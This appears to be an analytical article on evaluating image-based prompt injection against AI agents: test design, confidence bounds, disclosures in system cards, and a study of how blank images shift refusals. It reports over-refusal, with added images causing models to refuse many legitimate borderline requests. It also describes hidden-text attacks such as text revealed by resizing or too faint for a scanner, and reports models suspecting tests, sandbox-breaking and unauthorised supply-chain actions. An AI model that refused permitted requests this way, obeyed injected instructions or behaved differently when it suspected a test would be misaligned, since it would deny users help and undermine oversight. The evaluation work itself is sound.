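The wording of an attack can matter as much as its appearance. In Chen and colleagues' tool-call test, changing the style of wording raised the average success rate of a single attempt from 8.7% to 31.7%. An attack with weak wording could fail at every font size, and the tester would learn nothing about the effect of size.

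The table compares six tests. A dash means that the test's headline results leave the point open.

| Test | Size | Contrast | Position | Resizing | Adaptive attacks | Harmless controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VPI-Bench* | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gray Swan's attacks on GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | – | No, a fixed set | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as a defence | Against models, not defences | Exact outcome instead |
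| Zhao and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | One round against a defence | Clean images |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No | Blank, scrambled and harmless banners |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Random words |

Lee and colleagues varied the most properties, but they tested two models that detect AI-generated images, not agents. Chen and colleagues needed a harmless control less, because a model is very unlikely to make an unrelated tool call with exactly the attacker's details by chance. Controls matter more when the outcome is less specific, such as a wrong click, which any added banner might cause.

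Li and colleagues tested a detector rather than measuring how often attacks succeed, but their controls would be useful in other tests. They recommend using at least 20 different harmless commands so that the result doesn't depend on a few phrases.

### One hundred conditions

Suppose a tester chooses five text sizes, four contrast levels and five positions, which makes 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 conditions. The tester runs 100 independent trials of one of these conditions, such as pale 12-pixel text in the bottom right corner, and no attack succeeds.

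The success rate might still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate $p$ at which 100 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03.$$

So the tester can be fairly confident that attacks succeed less than about 3% of the time in that condition. The tester can't conclude anything about the other 99 conditions unless there is some reason to think attacks succeed at similar rates in them. The next table shows what the tester could conclude from other designs if every attack failed.

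| Design | Total trials | Conclusion at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trials of one condition | 100 | That condition's rate is below 3% |
| One trial of each condition | 100 | The average rate is below 3% |
| 100 trials of each condition | 10,000 | All 100 rates are below 7.3% |
| 250 trials of each condition | 25,000 | All 100 rates are below 3% |

The bound in the third row is higher than 3% because it has to hold for all 100 conditions at once, and with that many, some could produce 100 failures by luck.

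The second design needs few trials but can miss a serious weakness. If attacks succeed half the time in one condition and never in the others, the average rate is only 0.5%, and there is a 50% chance that the attack fails in the single trial of the weak condition and the weakness goes undetected. For security, the highest rate in the grid matters more than the average, because an attacker who finds the weak condition will succeed half the time.

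Researchers usually save effort by starting from one condition and changing one property at a time. Here that would test 12 combinations (1 + 4 + 3 + 4) and leave 88 untested. For example, Chen and colleagues varied size and contrast only at the top of the page, so they didn't test small or pale text in the centre.

As in a paired test, the trials should use different screenshots. The grid also covers only one way of preparing the image, so testing three detail settings would triple the conditions to 300.

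### What developers and governments disclose

A system card is a safety report that a developer publishes with a model. In the table below, "tested" means the developer reports such a test, and "not disclosed" means it reports related tests without saying whether they included this one. "Unconfirmed" means it is unclear whether the developer or institute has disclosed such a test. No entry is marked "not tested", because that would require a statement that nobody ran the test.

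| Model | Prompt injection in general | Instructions inside images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested | Not disclosed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Tested | Unconfirmed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Tested | Unconfirmed |
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with forbidden requests that combine text and images, and measured how often the model responded safely. The harmful request in these tests comes from the user, not from a third party as in a prompt injection, so a good score on one kind of test is little evidence of how the model would do on the other.

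OpenAI tested resistance to prompt injection with its own automated attacker and 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan. GPT-6 Astra resisted an average of 99.79% of the automated attacks that came through outside content. In the Gray Swan test, which covered coding, tool use and computer use, an attacker had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally hard and the attempts were independent, 8.5% would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt. The 8.5% could also come from a few scenarios in which the model is very vulnerable.

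Some of these instructions may have reached the model as pixels in screenshots, but the card's sections on vision and prompt injection don't report how many did, or how large or faint they were.

Anthropic also lists prompt injection among its tests of agents in the cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. In the card for Fable 5, the company reports that Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, had the best result yet seen on Gray Swan's benchmark.

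No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but according to The Decoder, this holds only with Auto Mode, which scans incoming data for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Without those safeguards, the attack success rate was 3.7%, higher than the 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5. Even with them, zero successes in 129 independent trials would leave an upper bound of about 2.3% on the true success rate.

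Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons-related information, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory section on misalignment. Prompt injection isn't one of its risk areas, but Google has separately attacked earlier Gemini models with injected instructions and used the results to improve later ones.

Accounts of government evaluations focus on what models do without an attacker. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) says that the institute and the evaluation groups METR and Frontier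 Design tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 before release. Neither article mentions instructions placed in images, but a short news report would probably leave this out even if the institute had tested it.

### "The Uncontrolled Variable"

Images can also affect safety scores without containing any instruction. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked whether models refuse more often when a request comes with an irrelevant image. They tested four commercial and seven open models, sending each request once as text alone and once with a blank white image. All requests in a condition had the same image, so it carried no information about any particular request.

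The table shows the results for the commercial models, with 100 requests of each kind. Borderline requests are harmless but sound potentially harmful. The first number in each cell is the percentage without an image, and the second is with the blank image.

| Model | Neutral requests refused | Borderline requests refused | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
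| GPT-4o-mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |

For three of the four models, the blank image raised the refusal rate for borderline requests by 23 to 51 points. Two of those three refused neutral requests no more often with the image than without it. The added refusals mainly affected people with legitimate questions about subjects such as privacy, self-harm or crime.

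The first sample of borderline requests covered only deception and harassment, because the researchers had taken the first 100 requests from a file sorted by topic. They repeated the test on the three affected models with 30 requests from each of ten topics. Refusals rose for every model on every topic, and the overall effect was larger than before.

The type of image mattered too. In the comparisons below, the model received an image both times and only the named property changed.

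| Change to the image | Model | Change in refusals of borderline requests |
|---|---|---|
| White to black | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +22 points |
| Blank to a caption about a landscape | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +30 points |
| Blank to a caption about a landscape | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28 points |
| Blank to a caption about a landscape | GPT-4o-mini | +1 point |
| 256×256 to 1536×1536 pixels, blank | Qwen3-VL-8B | +16 points |

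Other captions and drawings gave similar results, so the effect of added content didn't depend on one unusual file. The images were all easy to see, and the experiment didn't test faint or tiny details within a larger picture. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of physical safety in which a much smaller change had a large effect. Marking part of a scene with a red circle led to refusals 73.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for a white circle.

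Telling the models to disregard the image lowered refusals by only 6 to 12 points in the three affected models, so most of the increase remained. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had hardly reacted to the blank image, the same instruction raised refusals to 47%.

To find out why, the researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with different instructions and no attachment. It refused 14% of borderline requests with no instruction and 24% when told to respond to the text. Adding that any attached file was an irrelevant placeholder raised the rate to 40%, and replacing "file" with "image" made little difference (39%). Mentioning a possible attachment therefore accounted for 15 or 16 points of the increase, and the instruction to respond to the text accounted for the other 10.

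### What could explain the effect

In Qwen3-VL-8B, adding the largest blank image raised the refusal rate from 54% to 86%. The image added about 2,300 tokens, but adding the same amount of irrelevant text left the rate at 54%, so longer input doesn't explain the increase, at least in this model.

The blank image can raise refusals even without hidden moderation software. When the researchers ran Qwen3-VL-8B on their own servers with no filter, the image still raised refusals by 28 to 32 points in three separate experiments. Gemma 3 showed the same 7-point rise on their servers and through a commercial host. Three other open models showed no significant increase. The researchers chose Qwen3-VL-8B for closer study because its effect was large, so the more detailed findings may not apply to other models.

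A model might reasonably be more cautious with images if people attach them to risky requests more often. Zhang and colleagues had no data on real traffic, so they couldn't rule this out. But such a pattern wouldn't easily explain why a large blank image should call for more caution than a small one.

The direction of the effect also varied. The blank image raised the share of harmful requests that Pixtral-12B fulfilled from 48% to 81%. LLaVA-1.5 also became less safe, by 39 points. So a developer can't assume that attaching an image makes a model more cautious.

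Even when the image does reduce harmful answers, the extra refusals may cost more than the prevention is worth. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, the effect breaks even when one harmful answer is

$$k = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{\text{rise in refusals of harmless requests}}{\text{fall in harmful answers}}$$

times as bad as one unnecessary refusal. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the second fraction is 51/18, or about 2.8. If 1% of requests are harmful, $k$ is about 280. Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm in question, and the real share of harmful requests is unknown.

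Another AI model judged which responses were refusals, but the pattern held with three different judges. All four commercial models are older than the leading models of late 2026, and nobody has shown that the pattern persists in GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Comparing safety scores

Adding the blank image can reverse a ranking. Of the four commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fulfilled the most harmful requests without an image and the fewest with one. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from the highest refusal rate on borderline requests to the lowest. Some gaps between neighbouring models are small enough to be chance, but Claude's drop from 18 harmful answers to none is too large to be chance.

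Scores from text-only tests aren't comparable with scores from tests that attach images, even if the requests are the same. If a developer moved a benchmark from text to images between two releases, the newer model could seem safer only because of the images. A fixed correction wouldn't solve this, because the effect differs between versions of the same model. In three successive Qwen models, adding a blank image changed the refusal rate for borderline requests by 8, 1 and 28 percentage points.

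Tests of visual attacks have a similar weakness. If a tester makes text fainter by putting it on a darker background and the attack succeeds less often, the model may have failed to read the text, or the darker image may have made it refuse more. Testing a copy of each image without the text would help separate these explanations.

The tester should also record whether the agent completed the user's task, because an agent that refuses everything when it receives a dark screenshot would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless.

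### Testing prominent attacks first

Evaluators with a limited budget can reasonably start with attacks that a model can read easily, because these are often stronger. In Chen and colleagues' tests, clear text often redirected Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, while the faintest text never did. If a model fails on easily read attacks, the developer has found a problem to fix without having to test many conditions.

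Prominent attacks are also easier to prepare. The tester only has to place words on an image and doesn't need to know how a product resizes the image or check whether people can see the text. For their resizing attack, Zhao and colleagues generated 5,000 candidate images and trained an image generator on the 3,269 that worked. Even so, their finished images rarely led web agents to take a harmful action.

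But passing the prominent test doesn't show that a model will resist hidden content. In Zhao and colleagues' attack, the text becomes legible only when software shrinks the image. A full-size test can't detect such text, and making the full-size text larger and clearer would test a different weakness.

Faint instructions are usually weaker than prominent ones against the model alone, but they may succeed more often against a complete product that includes a scanner. The scanner may catch every prominent instruction and miss a faint one that the model can still read. Auto Mode's scanner is one of the two layers behind Opus 5's zero rate, so it matters whether that scanner reads faint text in images, but The Decoder doesn't report this.

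Training may have a similar effect. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, which should make them most resistant to the kinds of attack it produces. If those are mostly clear instructions, how well the models resist clear instructions is a poor guide to how well they resist other kinds of attack. The card doesn't describe the mix of attacks in enough detail to tell whether this is the case.

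A conspicuous attack might also make the model suspect that it is being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, according to Help Net Security, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Nobody appears to have tested whether a large planted command arouses more suspicion than a small one.

Finally, injection tests of any size use content that gives the model instructions. The blank images in *The Uncontrolled Variable* contained no words, so a developer could fix every weakness to written instructions and the model's refusals could still depend on the colour of a blank image.
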